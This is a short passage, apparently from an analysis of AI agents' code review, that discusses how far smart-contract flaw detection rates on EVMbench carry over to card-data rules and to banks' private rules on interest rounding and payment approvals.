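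Detection rates for flaws in smart contracts are therefore an uncertain guide to other financial code. They may carry over best to card-data rules that resemble general security advice, such as limits on who can read stored card numbers. They are a weaker guide to a bank's own rules on how to round interest or when a payment needs a second approval. A reviewer given those rules could check the code against them one at a time, which none of the agents in EVMbench had to do. But a bank's software may be much larger than a smart contract, and the model is unlikely to have seen similar private code in training.
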